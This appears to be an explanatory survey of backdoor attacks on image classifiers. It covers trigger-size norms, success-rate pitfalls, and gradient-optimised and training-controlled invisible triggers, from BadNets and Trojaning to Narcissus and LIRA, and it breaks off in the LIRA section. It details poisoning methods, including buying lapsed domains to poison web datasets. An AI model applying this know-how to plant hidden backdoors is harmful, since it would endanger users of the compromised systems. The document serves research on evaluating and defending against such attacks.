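# Invisible backdoor triggers in image classifiers made by gradient optimisation and control of training

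## Backdoors in image classifiers and how they are measured

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour of a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Its trigger is a change to the picture, such as a coloured square near the edge, a pair of reading glasses on a face, or a faint pattern spread over every pixel. A backdoored classifier performs about as well on ordinary pictures as one without a backdoor, but it assigns pictures with the trigger to the target class, which the attacker chose in advance.

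Early backdoors mostly used visible triggers. Much of the later research concerns triggers that a person looking at the picture would miss, and two techniques recur in it. One uses gradients, which are also used to train the classifier, to search for a very small pattern that still works. In the other, the attacker controls the training and shapes the classifier to respond to a pattern that would otherwise be too weak to work. Both raise the question of how much reliability the attacker loses by making the trigger smaller, and answering it requires careful definitions of "small" and "reliable".

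### How training puts a backdoor into a classifier

The classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and applies a fixed non-linear function. The values that the inner layers compute from an image are called its features. The last layer outputs a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer.

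Training starts from a collection of images x₁, x₂, … with labels y₁, y₂, … and looks for weights θ that make the total loss small:

L(θ) = Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) stands for the network's probabilities on image i, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the probability of the given label falls. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so practitioners use gradient descent. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Each step moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

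θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

η sets the length of the step. In practice, each step uses a small batch of images. After many thousands of steps, the network labels most training images correctly and, ideally, most new images too.

This procedure does not check whether labels are correct, and Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* how an attacker can exploit that. They copied a random selection of the training images, pasted a small pattern onto each copy, gave the copies the label they wanted and added them to the training set. The pattern is the only feature the copies all share, and the clean images lack it. Weights that detect the pattern therefore lower the loss on all the copies while barely raising it on the clean images, so gradient descent tends to find them.

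Their first test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a different target digit. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to assign the target label to at most 0.09% of the triggered images. In a variant of the attack, the researchers saw filters in the network's first layer that appeared to be used only for recognising the trigger.

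The better-known experiment concerned American road signs. Gu and colleagues trained a detector to tell stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart, and for the trigger they used a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, placed at the bottom of the sign. The backdoored detector labelled 90.3% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. That figure is its attack success rate: the share of triggered test images that a model assigns to the target class. Its clean accuracy, the accuracy on images without the trigger, averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained detector. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (One photograph is a demonstration and not a success rate.)

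Average clean accuracy can hide a large drop in a single class. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, the average fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, which a buyer might attribute to chance, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A claim that a backdoor "does not affect clean accuracy" is stronger when backed by per-class figures, and it always needs a comparison with a model of the same design trained without the backdoor.

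An attacker can also compute gradients with respect to the picture's pixels while keeping the network's weights fixed. These gradients show how each pixel affects the loss, so the attacker can adjust the pixels step by step until the network changes its answer. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example, and it works even against an honestly trained network. Gu and colleagues distinguished adversarial examples, which exploit bugs in models that nobody has tampered with, from backdoors, which an attacker puts into the model. Gradient-made triggers make this distinction somewhat less clear, because the search for a trigger can begin from a weakness that the network already has.

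### Who controls what

What an attacker can achieve depends on how much of the process they control. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs many attacks against many defences under common conditions, sorts attacks into two groups on this basis. A data-only attacker can alter some of the training images or labels, but someone else runs the training. A training-controlling attacker runs or alters the training and hands over the finished model.

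Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, gave an early measure of how few poisoned images a backdoor attack needs. Their attacker could only add labelled pictures to the training set of a face-recognition network, and knew neither the network's design nor the rest of its training data. Adding about 50 pictures to some 600,000 clean ones gave an attack success rate above 90%. The poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker has added or altered, was thus below 0.01%. Published experiments generally use much higher rates. Wu and colleagues test rates from 0.1% to 10%, or 50 to 5,000 images on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes.

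Such an attacker can tamper with datasets scraped from the web. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied datasets such as LAION-400M, whose maintainers distribute a list of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the images from those addresses. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose registration has lapsed, and anyone who buys such a domain controls what later users download from it. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images, or roughly 40,000. They knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset at the time. After they warned the maintainers, those of six of the ten datasets they examined adopted integrity checks.

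The share that $60 would have bought is similar to the share that Chen and colleagues needed, but the two attackers can change different things. Someone who buys a domain controls the images but not the captions, while Chen and colleagues chose both images and labels. Other attackers can change only the labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reran one such attack, called FLIP. With 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels changed (3%), the trained network classified 99.7% of triggered truck images as "deer", although the trigger had never appeared in a training image. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%. "Data-only" therefore covers several kinds of attacker, and a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which data the attacker could change.

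An attacker can control training when the user outsources it. In the case Gu and colleagues describe, a customer sends a training set and a network design to a hired trainer, who returns the weights. The customer accepts the model if its accuracy on held-out images is high enough. A dishonest trainer can add training images, change the training settings or set the weights by hand, as long as the design stays the same and the model passes the accuracy check. This check is weak because the held-out images do not contain the trigger.

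Someone who downloads a model is in much the same position. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored American sign detector on clean Swedish signs, as a user who wanted a Swedish detector might do. The retrained detector was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger, so part of the backdoor had survived. Gu and colleagues also found that in 2017, 22 of the entries in one popular model repository had no checksum to show whether a file had been swapped. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning attacks, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note that the two routes can combine when a user downloads an untrusted model and then trains it further on data from untrusted sources.

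Some attacks do not fit neatly into one category. Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to alter the training, and adjusted its settings in some of the digit experiments, yet Wu and colleagues list BadNets as a data-only attack, since it needs only patched and relabelled images. The distinction matters most for faint triggers. A data-only attacker has to fix the trigger in advance and hope that the model learns it through ordinary training, whereas an attacker who controls training can, as Wu and colleagues put it, learn the trigger and the weights together. The poisoning rate hardly constrains the second attacker, so comparing it with a data-only attacker's rate does little to show which attack is harder to carry out.

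### Invisible triggers and undetectable backdoors

Papers on this subject use "stealthy", "invisible" and "undetectable" loosely, and the words can refer to different things. A trigger is invisible if a person who looks at the image containing it, perhaps beside the original, does not notice the change. Establishing this requires tests with human viewers. Undetectability is a property of the model, and means that an inspector who examines the network cannot tell that it has a backdoor.

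*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines this second idea exactly. It compares an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that also produces a secret key. With the key, the attacker can take any input and find another one very close to it that receives a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the dishonest procedure's models from the honest procedure's. In the "black-box" version of the definition, an inspector may only submit inputs and look at the answers, and must be unable to find even one input on which the two models differ. In the "white-box" version, the inspector can read all the weights and still cannot tell the models apart. The definition requires separately that the inputs be close and that the models be indistinguishable, and a backdoor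 can meet one requirement without the other.

A yellow square on a stop sign is plainly visible, for instance, but leaves no trace in a test on clean images. Backdoors whose triggers are hard to see but which leave traces elsewhere are also common. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish three places where a backdoor may show: the input image, the features and the weights. They found that twelve attacks designed to be inconspicuous in the image or the features left prominent backdoor-related neurons in the network. They also cite evidence that triggers invisible in the image can stand out more in the features than visible ones do. They conjecture that a trigger that changes the pixels less must have a stronger effect inside the network to change the answer. If so, making a trigger less visible tends to make the backdoor more conspicuous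 elsewhere, and measuring the trigger's visibility does not establish how easily the backdoor can be detected.

### Measuring the size of a trigger

Most experiments measure the trigger with a norm, a single number for the size of the difference between the original image and the altered one. Let δ be the list of changes, one for each colour value in the picture. Three norms are in common use:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ at all. (Some authors count colour values instead, of which each pixel has three.)
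- L2 is the overall magnitude, √(Σ δⱼ²): square every change, add the squares and take the root.
- L∞ is the largest single change, max |δⱼ|.

Experimenters who limit the size of the trigger usually limit its L∞ norm. This limit, written ε, is the trigger budget: no colour value may change by more than ε in either direction. Budgets are written as fractions such as 8/255 because image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

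A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all, here scaled from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes a square of 3 by 3 pixels from black to white, 27 colour values change by 1 each, so L2 is √27, or about 5.20. If an attacker instead changes every colour value by 8/255, L2 is 8/255 times √3,072, or about 1.74. Dey and Islam used a similar pair of triggers, a patch in one corner and a faint wave over nearly the whole image. They give the number of pixels and the peak change for each, which together set an upper limit on L2.

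| Trigger on a 32×32 image | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch, full range | 9 | 5.20 | 1 |
| 8/255 on every value | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| Patch of Dey and Islam | 9 | at most 4.06 | 0.78 |
| Wave of Dey and Islam | 951 | at most 1.26 | 0.02 |

The spread change is more than a hundred times larger than the patch by L0, but the patch is about thirty times larger by L∞ and about three times larger by L2. The L2 ranking depends on the strength chosen for the spread change, which would have the same L2 norm as the patch at about 24/255. A paper that reports a "minimal" trigger has therefore minimised one particular measure of size, and an attack that looks better than its rivals under one norm may look worse under another.

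The norms also ignore where the changes fall. Adding 8/255 to every value makes the whole picture slightly brighter. Adding it to half the pixels and subtracting it from the other half, in a checkerboard, gives the same three norms but a quite different texture. Papers on backdoors often report three other scores from image research that are meant to come closer to what a viewer sees. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the largest possible colour value with the average squared change, on a logarithmic scale in decibels, and is higher for more similar images. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images and averages the results. It equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS, learned perceptual image patch similarity, feeds both images to a trained neural network and measures the distance between their features, so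 it is lower for more similar images.

For images of a given size, PSNR is L2 in another form. The two measures therefore rank any two triggers the same way, and reporting a high PSNR alongside a small L2 adds no information. In the worked example, the patch has a PSNR of about 20.6 decibels and the spread change has one of about 30.1.

### When the success rate misleads

Researchers compute attack success rate in at least three ways. The most common is to put the trigger on every test image and measure the share that the model assigns to the target class. This counts images that already belong to the target class as successes, even though the model would have given them that label without the trigger.

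*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) compute the success rate only on images from outside the target class. This removes most of the problem, but a model without a backdoor still misclassifies some of these images as the target class. Dey and Islam measured this error rate by training a network on clean labels and then testing it with the trigger. The network classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer, but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. A success rate of 6% would therefore be a clear sign of a backdoor for trucks and deer, but no evidence of one for dogs and cats.

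*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter measure, the flip rate, alongside the usual one. The flip rate is the fraction of images from outside the target class that the model labels as the target class with the trigger but not without it. It therefore does not count images that the model already mislabels as the target without the trigger.

The two measures can differ greatly. One of their tests used a ResNet-50, a widely used network design, and Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue with two classes, tumour and no tumour. The target was "no tumour". An older method called Latent scored 57.0% by the usual measure, averaged over five training runs, and 1.9% by the flip rate. The trigger changed almost no predictions, but a reader who saw only the higher figure would think the attack worked more often than not.

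A simple example shows how a figure like 57% can arise. This example assumes that half of the test images belong to the target class, that the model classifies 83% of each class correctly (the Latent model's overall accuracy on this test was 83.3%), and that the trigger has no effect. The model then assigns 83% of the target-class images and 17% of the others to the target class, so the usual success rate is 50%. Without the target-class images, the success rate is 17%, and the flip rate is zero.

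No fixed correction converts one measure into the other. On the same test, another older method, FAB, scored 87.8% by the usual measure and 58.3% by the flip rate. That is about 30 points lower, whereas Latent's score fell by 55. The flip rate is itself biased against the attacker, because images from other classes that the model already mistakes for the target can never count as flips but stay in the denominator. In the example above, even a perfect trigger could not score more than 83%.

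The error in the usual measure is largest with two classes and shrinks as the number of classes grows. Jin and colleagues also tested their own backdoor on ten classes of handwritten digits, after a user had retrained the model on such digits. The usual success rate was 10.4%, but the model had already assigned 10.3% of the images to the target digit before the trigger was added, and the flip rate was 0.04%. With 200 classes of equal size, target-class images would add at most half a percentage point.

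## Experiments that shrink a fixed trigger by gradient descent

A trigger that changes every colour value only slightly can still have a large effect if all the changes push the classifier the same way. The attacker can use gradients to find such changes. A very simple classifier is enough to show how much gradients help.

### Why the direction of a change matters

Suppose a classifier computes a single score for the target class, w·x, by multiplying each of the 3,072 colour values in an image x by a weight in w and adding up the products. If w has length 1 and all the weights have the same size, some positive and some negative, then each weight has size 1/√3,072, or about 0.018.

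The attacker may change every colour value by 8/255. If each change has the same sign as its weight, all the contributions add up, and the score rises by

3,072 × (8/255) × (1/√3,072) = (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves up or down by only 8/255, or about 0.03. The aligned pattern has the same L0, L2 and L∞ norms but about 55 times the effect. The 3×3 black-to-white patch also has less effect than the aligned pattern. It changes 27 values and moves the score by at most 0.49, although its L2 norm is three times as large.

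The gradient of w·x with respect to the image is w, so a single calculation gives the attacker the right sign for every pixel. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image and changes as the pattern grows, so attackers repeat the calculation many times to find the same kind of alignment.

A backdoor attacker can change w by training on triggered images, whereas someone making adversarial examples has to work with a fixed w. If the trigger has random signs and training adds to w a component of length c along the trigger, the trigger moves the score by about 1.74 × c more than before. At c = 1, the random trigger works as well as the aligned one did before training, but the change to w is as long as the original w. This change also shifts the scores of clean images that happen to resemble the trigger.

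This is why even faint hand-made patterns can work. Optimising the pattern reduces how much the model must learn, so in experiments an attack may need fewer poisoned images or less training, or work with a fainter trigger. Comparing attacks on one of these three measures is fair only if the experiments keep the other two constant.

### Visible triggers tuned to one neuron

This line of work began with visible triggers. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) considered an attacker who has a trained network but none of its training data. The attacker chooses the trigger's shape, such as a square or a company logo, and its position in the image, then picks a neuron in one of the network's inner layers. Gradient descent adjusts the pixels inside the shape to maximise that neuron's output. In a face-recognition network, this raised the output from 0 to 107. The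 attacker then retrains the layers after the neuron so that a high output makes the network classify the image as the target person. The retraining uses synthetic images, also made by gradient descent, in place of the missing training data.

Liu and colleagues avoid using an arbitrary logo as the trigger because it tends to affect most neurons a little and none of them much. Retraining would then have to enlarge many weights to turn these small effects into a confident answer, which would disturb the recognition of ordinary faces. In the linear example, c represents this same side effect.

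The choice of neuron made a large difference. With a neuron that had strong connections to the layer before it, the network classified 91.6% of triggered pictures of people it already knew as the target, and clean accuracy was 71.7%. With a randomly chosen neuron, whose output the trigger could not change, the figures were 47.4% and 57.3%. When the researchers tried to drive the target person's output directly, success on known faces was 18.7%, against 100% for the inner neuron. They attributed this partly to the retraining, which changes only the layers after the chosen neuron and so has nothing to change when that neuron is in the output layer.

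Making these triggers less visible was expensive. As the trigger went from opaque to 70% transparent, success on known faces fell from 98.8% to 36.2%, while clean accuracy stayed near 72%. On strangers' faces it fell only to 91.0%, presumably because the network had no confident answer to override. (The transparency labels may not be consistent. The paper's overview lists 95.5% success on known faces for a trigger it also describes as 70% transparent.)

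Spreading the trigger out did not help either. A watermark covering the whole picture reached 59.1%, against 95.5% for a compact logo. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's pooling layers, which pass on only the strongest response in each region and so favour concentrated triggers. The linear example has no pooling layers, so it exaggerates the advantage of a spread-out pattern in networks that have them.

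### Hand-made and optimised patterns at the same peak

In *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) compared a hand-made faint trigger with an optimised one. Their attacker adds relabelled images to the training set. Most of the tests used GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and each backdoor had to make the classifier label one kind of sign as one other kind, such as "keep right" as "keep left".

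The hand-made trigger brightens one pixel in every 2×2 block by 10 levels out of 255. To make the optimised trigger, the attacker needs a trained network, which can be a stand-in for the victim's. For each image in the source class, the algorithm estimates the smallest extra change that would move it to the boundary of the target class. It approximates the difference between the two class scores as linear, so the change follows the gradient of that difference, and its size is the gap between the scores divided by the gradient's length. The algorithm adds each change to a running total shared by all the images and clips the total so that no value exceeds 10 levels.

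The clipped pattern only has to bring images closer to the target class, not make the stand-in network misclassify them. Training on the poisoned images then teaches the classifier to associate the pattern with that class. The table gives attack success rates averaged over five pairs of signs.

| Attacker's images | Poisoned images | Hand-made pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training set | 10,000 | 88.2% | 97.6% |
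| From the training set | 4,000 | 72.1% | 94.8% |
| From outside it | 10,000 | 50.9% | 91.6% |
| From outside it | 4,000 | 22.0% | 88.1% |

Ten thousand images were just under 5% of the training set. The optimised pattern did better in every comparison, and its lead was widest where the attacker had the fewest resources. Liao and colleagues suggest that a network must be trained on many varied images containing an arbitrary pattern before it learns the pattern rather than the particular pictures, whereas it already responds partly to an optimised one. The results for the hand-made pattern are erratic, though. With images from the training set, 8,000 poisoned images gave 93.2%, a higher figure than 10,000 gave, so differences of a few points mean little here.

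The two triggers may also differ in overall strength. Both have a maximum change of 10 levels, but the hand-made pattern changes only a quarter of the pixels, while the optimised one can change all of them. The hand-made pattern's L2 norm is about 1.09 if it changes all three colours of its pixels, and the optimised pattern's could be as high as 2.17.

Another of their tests is a fairer comparison. When the attacker poisoned the data for an update of an existing network, an optimised pattern with a peak of 6 levels did about as well as a hand-made one with a peak of 10. The optimised pattern's L2 norm is at most 1.30, so it may have been no smaller overall than the hand-made one, and its maker also knew the network under attack. Optimisation clearly lowered the peak change that the attack needed, but it is much less clear whether it lowered the overall magnitude.

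The hand-made pattern was enough on easier images. With handwritten digits, a pattern that brightened ten training images by a single level made the network classify zeros as twos nearly 100% of the time. Digits sit on a plain background, so clean images contain almost nothing that resembles the pattern, and the network can learn it easily. On CIFAR-10, both kinds of trigger made an updated public network classify aeroplanes as birds in over 98% of cases.

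Blurring the test images cut the optimised pattern's success by 34.6% at a peak of 6 levels, but hardly affected the hand-made pattern at a peak of 10. Liao and colleagues infer that blurring destroys the fine structure that pushes images towards the target class.

### Noise optimised under three norms

Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, joined the two ideas. They kept the inner neuron of the Trojaning attack, dropped the fixed shape, and made the size of the trigger part of what the optimisation minimises. The attacker looks for a pattern α that makes this quantity small:

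θ‖A(α) − c·A(α₀)‖₂ + λ‖α‖ₚ

α₀ is random noise, the starting point of the search. A(α) is the response of one or more chosen neurons in the network's second-to-last layer when the input is α. Li and colleagues choose neurons with large weights leading to the target class, and found that a single one was enough. The number c is greater than 1, so c·A(α₀) is a target response several times as strong as the one that the random noise produced. The first term measures how far the neuron still is from that target. The second term is the trigger's size, where p is 2, 0 or ∞ according to the norm. θ and λ set how much each term counts.

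The terms conflict because a stronger response generally needs a larger pattern. In the linear case, early in the search, the response can grow while the pattern shrinks, because random noise is badly aligned with a neuron's weights. A perfectly aligned pattern on 3,072 values could produce ten times the response of typical random noise with less than a fifth of its L2 norm. The conflict starts once the pattern is aligned, after which each further cut in size reduces the response proportionally.

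Because the terms conflict, Li and colleagues prioritise them in turn. In the first phase the response term dominates, so the neuron's output rises and then levels off, and the pattern can grow. In the second phase they make θ very small, so the search mostly shrinks the pattern, using ever smaller steps to preserve the increase in the neuron's output. They stop when the norm reaches a chosen threshold. A high threshold leaves a trigger that is easier for people to see and for the classifier to learn.

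The attacker then poisons the training set in the usual way, with relabelled images, and retrains the existing network on it. The trigger is universal, meaning the same pattern goes on every image.

This design is limited because the search measures the neuron's response to the noise alone, although the trigger will later be added to a photograph. If the neuron were linear, its responses to the noise and the photograph would add up, but in a deep network they may not. As a check, Li and colleagues added each kind of trigger to 10,000 test images and found that the neuron's average response roughly tripled. They measured this in the retrained networks, so part of the rise may come from the retraining.

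The other limit is that Li and colleagues' algorithm does not solve the problem they first describe. They present the attack as a nested problem, in which the best trigger is the one that works best after the network has trained on it. Their algorithm instead fixes the trigger using the original network and then trains the network on it. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2021), in *LIRA*, later learned the trigger and the classifier together.

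The three norms require different searches. The L2 norm changes smoothly with every value, so gradient descent can reduce it directly, producing faint noise over the whole picture.

The L0 norm is the number of changed pixels, which has no useful gradient, so Li and colleagues start with all the pixels free to change. In each round, they estimate how much each pixel's change has contributed to the neuron's response and freeze the pixel that contributed least. They repeat this until only a few pixels are left, which may change a great deal.

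The L∞ norm depends only on the largest single change. A gradient step lowers only that value, another value then becomes the largest, and the search oscillates without improving. Li and colleagues therefore set a cap, penalised every value that exceeded it, and lowered the cap slightly each time no value did.

### What the three versions achieved

The main tests used ResNet-18, a common network design, on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. On both CIFAR datasets, the L2 triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time at every size tested, including norms below 5. On GTSRB, the success rate rose above 80% only when the norm exceeded 9. Clean accuracy stayed close to the original networks' 92.5% on CIFAR-10, 73.4% on CIFAR-100 and 95.3% on GTSRB.

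The smallest workable norm depends on the network and the poisoning rate and can shift ninefold when both change, so the GTSRB threshold does not seem to be a property of traffic signs. In a later test, Li and colleagues used a smaller network and a 10% poisoning rate, and an L2 trigger with a norm of 1 succeeded 91.9% of the time.

Networks learned the L0 triggers faster, with attack success passing 90% within a few epochs (passes through the training set), compared with more than ten for L2 triggers. L0 triggers also reached higher success rates, up to 100% on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy fell by at most 0.58 percentage points. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that L0 triggers are also easier for people to spot, because they strongly alter a few pixels.

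The experiments estimated visibility with LPIPS and PASS, a score that aligns two images and then computes their structural similarity. PASS is 1 for identical images. The experiments also compared their triggers with a plainly visible one from the Trojaning attack.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 PASS | CIFAR-10 LPIPS | GTSRB PASS | GTSRB LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaning attack | 0.961 | 0.041 | 0.892 | 0.032 |
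| L2 version, norm 10 | 0.998 | 0.016 | 0.991 | 0.006 |
| L0 version, norm 5 | 0.991 | 0.031 | 0.961 | 0.026 |
| L∞ version, norm 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.030 | 0.890 | 0.029 |

The L2 version is the most similar to the original on every measure. Li and colleagues write that their triggers score better than the Trojan trigger. This is mostly true, but on GTSRB the L∞ trigger's PASS is no better (0.890 against 0.892) and its LPIPS is only slightly better. A pattern with a small maximum change can still be conspicuous if almost every pixel changes by nearly that much.

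Li and colleagues never state the scale of their colour values, so their norms can be used to rank their own triggers but not to compare them with a budget such as 8/255. If the values run from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 5 is close to the 5.20 of a 3×3 patch that turns from black to white, and it amounts to about 23 levels out of 255 when spread evenly over the picture. A change of that size is hard to call "extremely small", as they do. However, at least one of their figures cannot be on this scale. They list an L2 norm of 24.0 for what appears to be an L0 trigger of 25 pixels, and the maximum for such a trigger on a scale from 0 to 1 is 8.7.

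The reported L∞ sizes are inconsistent. The description of the method gives thresholds of 0.11 to 0.15, an example picture is labelled 0.16, and the comparisons with other attacks use 0.1. According to the results section, however, the search got stuck below 0.6, so the triggers tested there were larger than 0.6.

Rounding might explain the difference between 0.1 and 0.11. In one comparison, an L∞ trigger with 99.5% success on CIFAR-10 has an L2 norm of 6.06. Spread over the image's 3,072 values, that norm requires a peak of at least 0.109. The paper doesn't explain why either figure differs from 0.6, and it gives no reliable minimum for an L∞ trigger.

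In the same comparison, the L2 trigger had an L2 norm of 20.0 and succeeded 96.4% of the time, so the L∞ trigger was both smaller by L2 and more reliable. The search evidently does not find the smallest trigger, even by the norm it is meant to minimise. It stops at a threshold that the researchers set, so these experiments give upper limits on the minimum size of a working trigger.

Li and colleagues also ran a trigger-inversion defence. The classes it flagged included the true target class for all three universal versions but not for some narrower variants.

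### Text hidden in the lowest bits

This paper also reports a worst case of 68% on handwritten digits, but that figure comes from its other method, which does not optimise the trigger. Li and colleagues did not test their optimised triggers on handwritten digits, so the figure does not measure any loss from making an optimised trigger invisible.

In that other method, the trigger is a piece of text, such as the word "Apple" repeated a hundred times. A computer stores each colour value as eight binary digits, or bits, and changing the lowest bit changes the value by only one level out of 255. The attacker turns the text into bits and writes them over the lowest bits of the image, one after another. If the text is too long to fit, the rest goes into the second-lowest bits.

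The word "Apple" repeated 100 times is 500 characters, or 4,000 bits. In a CIFAR-10 image, these replace all 3,072 lowest bits and 928 of the second-lowest bits, so no colour value changes by more than three levels, and most change by one level or not at all. The same bits are hidden in every image, but the resulting pixel changes vary with the image's original bits.

Each of these backdoors made the network label images from one class as one other class. On handwritten digits, Li and colleagues tried all 90 pairs, and the 68.2% was for turning twos into sixes. They suspect that some pairs of classes lie further apart inside the network, making a shortcut between them harder to learn, and they expect a longer text to help. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked well for all 90 pairs. Poisoning 4% of the source class gave a success rate of 96.6%, while GTSRB needed 22% for a similar result. As a control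 on GTSRB, the researchers relabelled images without hiding any text in them. The success rate was between 0% and 2%, so the networks had learned to detect the hidden bits.

Longer text made the backdoor more reliable and much quicker to learn. On CIFAR-10, with 5% poisoning, a 200-character trigger took 300 epochs of retraining and a 600-character trigger took 11, and the success rate rose steadily with length between the two. The shorter text fills about half of the lowest bits, while the longer one fills all of them and more than half of the second-lowest, which makes the picture measurably less like the original. A fainter trigger therefore needs more training, and an attack with a good success rate can still be slow to install. To make the classifier read fours as sevens, a visible four-pixel trigger needed 5 epochs, while the 500-character text needed 20 and reached a slightly lower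 success rate.

The text pattern's peak of three levels out of 255 appears to be smaller than that of any of the paper's optimised triggers. The comparison is loose, since the text only had to work on one source class at a time. Still, the result fits the linear example, where an attacker who can retrain the model enough does not have to align a very faint pattern with anything beforehand.

### Triggers borrowed from adversarial examples

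Later designs start from a pattern that already works to some extent without a backdoor. A targeted universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that pushes many different images towards one chosen class in a normally trained network. Liao and colleagues had used a version restricted to one source class. *AdvDoor* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) used such a perturbation as a backdoor trigger and reported a success rate of around 98%.

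*Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) used the idea to avoid relabelling the poisoned images. Most of the attacks so far do relabel them, and a person who checks the training set could notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. If the attacker leaves the labels correct and puts an arbitrary trigger only on images of the target class, training does little to make the network learn the trigger, because the ordinary content of the picture is already enough to predict the label. On CIFAR-10, with 25 poisoned images, a fixed patch succeeded 88.1% of the time with false labels and 2.6% with correct ones.

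Zeng and colleagues concluded that the trigger itself should look to the network like evidence for the class. They search for the pattern δ that minimises

Σ ℓ(f(x + δ), t), with no value of δ larger than ε

where t is the target class, the sum runs over images x that already belong to it, and ℓ is the usual training loss. A universal adversarial perturbation carries images of other classes across a boundary. This pattern instead makes images of the target class even more typical of it. The attacker needs no images from the victim's other classes, since the direction depends mainly on what the target images have in common.

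The attacker needs a network f to compute the gradients. Zeng and colleagues trained a stand-in on related images from other sources and then adjusted it on the target class. The stand-in did not need the same design as the victim's network. Across nine pairings of three designs, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 82% to 100%, and matching designs did not always work best.

Liu and colleagues had tried something similar without success when they drove the target output directly. Two differences probably matter. Their trigger had to fit inside a small shape, while this one covers the whole image. They also retrained only the layers after the chosen neuron, while here the victim trains the entire network on the poisoned data.

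The largest gain was a reduction in the number of poisoned images needed. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 25 images (0.05% of the training set) gave a success rate of 97.4%. Three images gave 99.9% on a set of celebrity faces, and 50 gave 85.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On all three datasets, clean accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of clean networks' accuracy.

Xu and colleagues reran AdvDoor and Narcissus in their comparison of twelve inconspicuous attacks, with a default poisoning rate of 5%. Before any attempt at repair, AdvDoor succeeded essentially every time on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, while Narcissus had success rates of 99.6%, 97.2% and 81.3% respectively. Xu and colleagues argue that such adversarial triggers change the network less because they build on features it already uses. In the linear example, such a trigger starts out aligned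 with w. Zeng and colleagues think that this reuse of features also makes the backdoor harder to remove without reducing clean accuracy.

When a trigger resembles an adversarial example, many of its successes might occur without a backdoor, so testing it on a clean network matters more than usual. Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.44% for a clean network on CIFAR-10, which would be low enough to show that the attack needs the backdoor, but they do not specify which attack's trigger they tested.

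Zeng and colleagues also obtained their headline figures with a stronger trigger at test time than in training. In training, the trigger changed no colour value by more than 16/255. At test time they magnified it threefold, to 48/255, reasoning that people inspect test images less closely than training data. At that strength, the trigger's L2 norm can reach 10.4 on a CIFAR-10 image, twice that of the black-to-white patch. When they lowered the training limit to 2/255 and kept the 25 poisoned images, the success rate was about 31%.

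## Experiments that train the trigger and the classifier together

LIRA reports a 100% success rate with a trigger limit of 0.005 (about 1.3/255), which is even tighter than the limit at which Narcissus lost most of its success. But LIRA's attacker runs the training, while the Narcissus attacker only poisons some of the data.

In the linear example, a perfectly aligned trigger moves the score by 1.74 with a budget of 8/255, but by only 0.28 with a budget of 0.005. To get the same effect from the fainter trigger, the attacker has to use control of training to make the classifier about six times as sensitive in that direction.

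Ordinary training on poisoned data may not teach the network to respond to the trigger. If triggered images are a small part of the training set, the network can reach a low total loss without learning the labels the attacker gave them. Nguyen and Tran (2021) saw this in *WaNet*, where the trigger was a slight warp applied to one training image in ten. As they weakened the warp, the attack's success rate fell but clean accuracy stayed stable. They attribute this to the network treating the faintly warped images as ordinary images with wrong labels.

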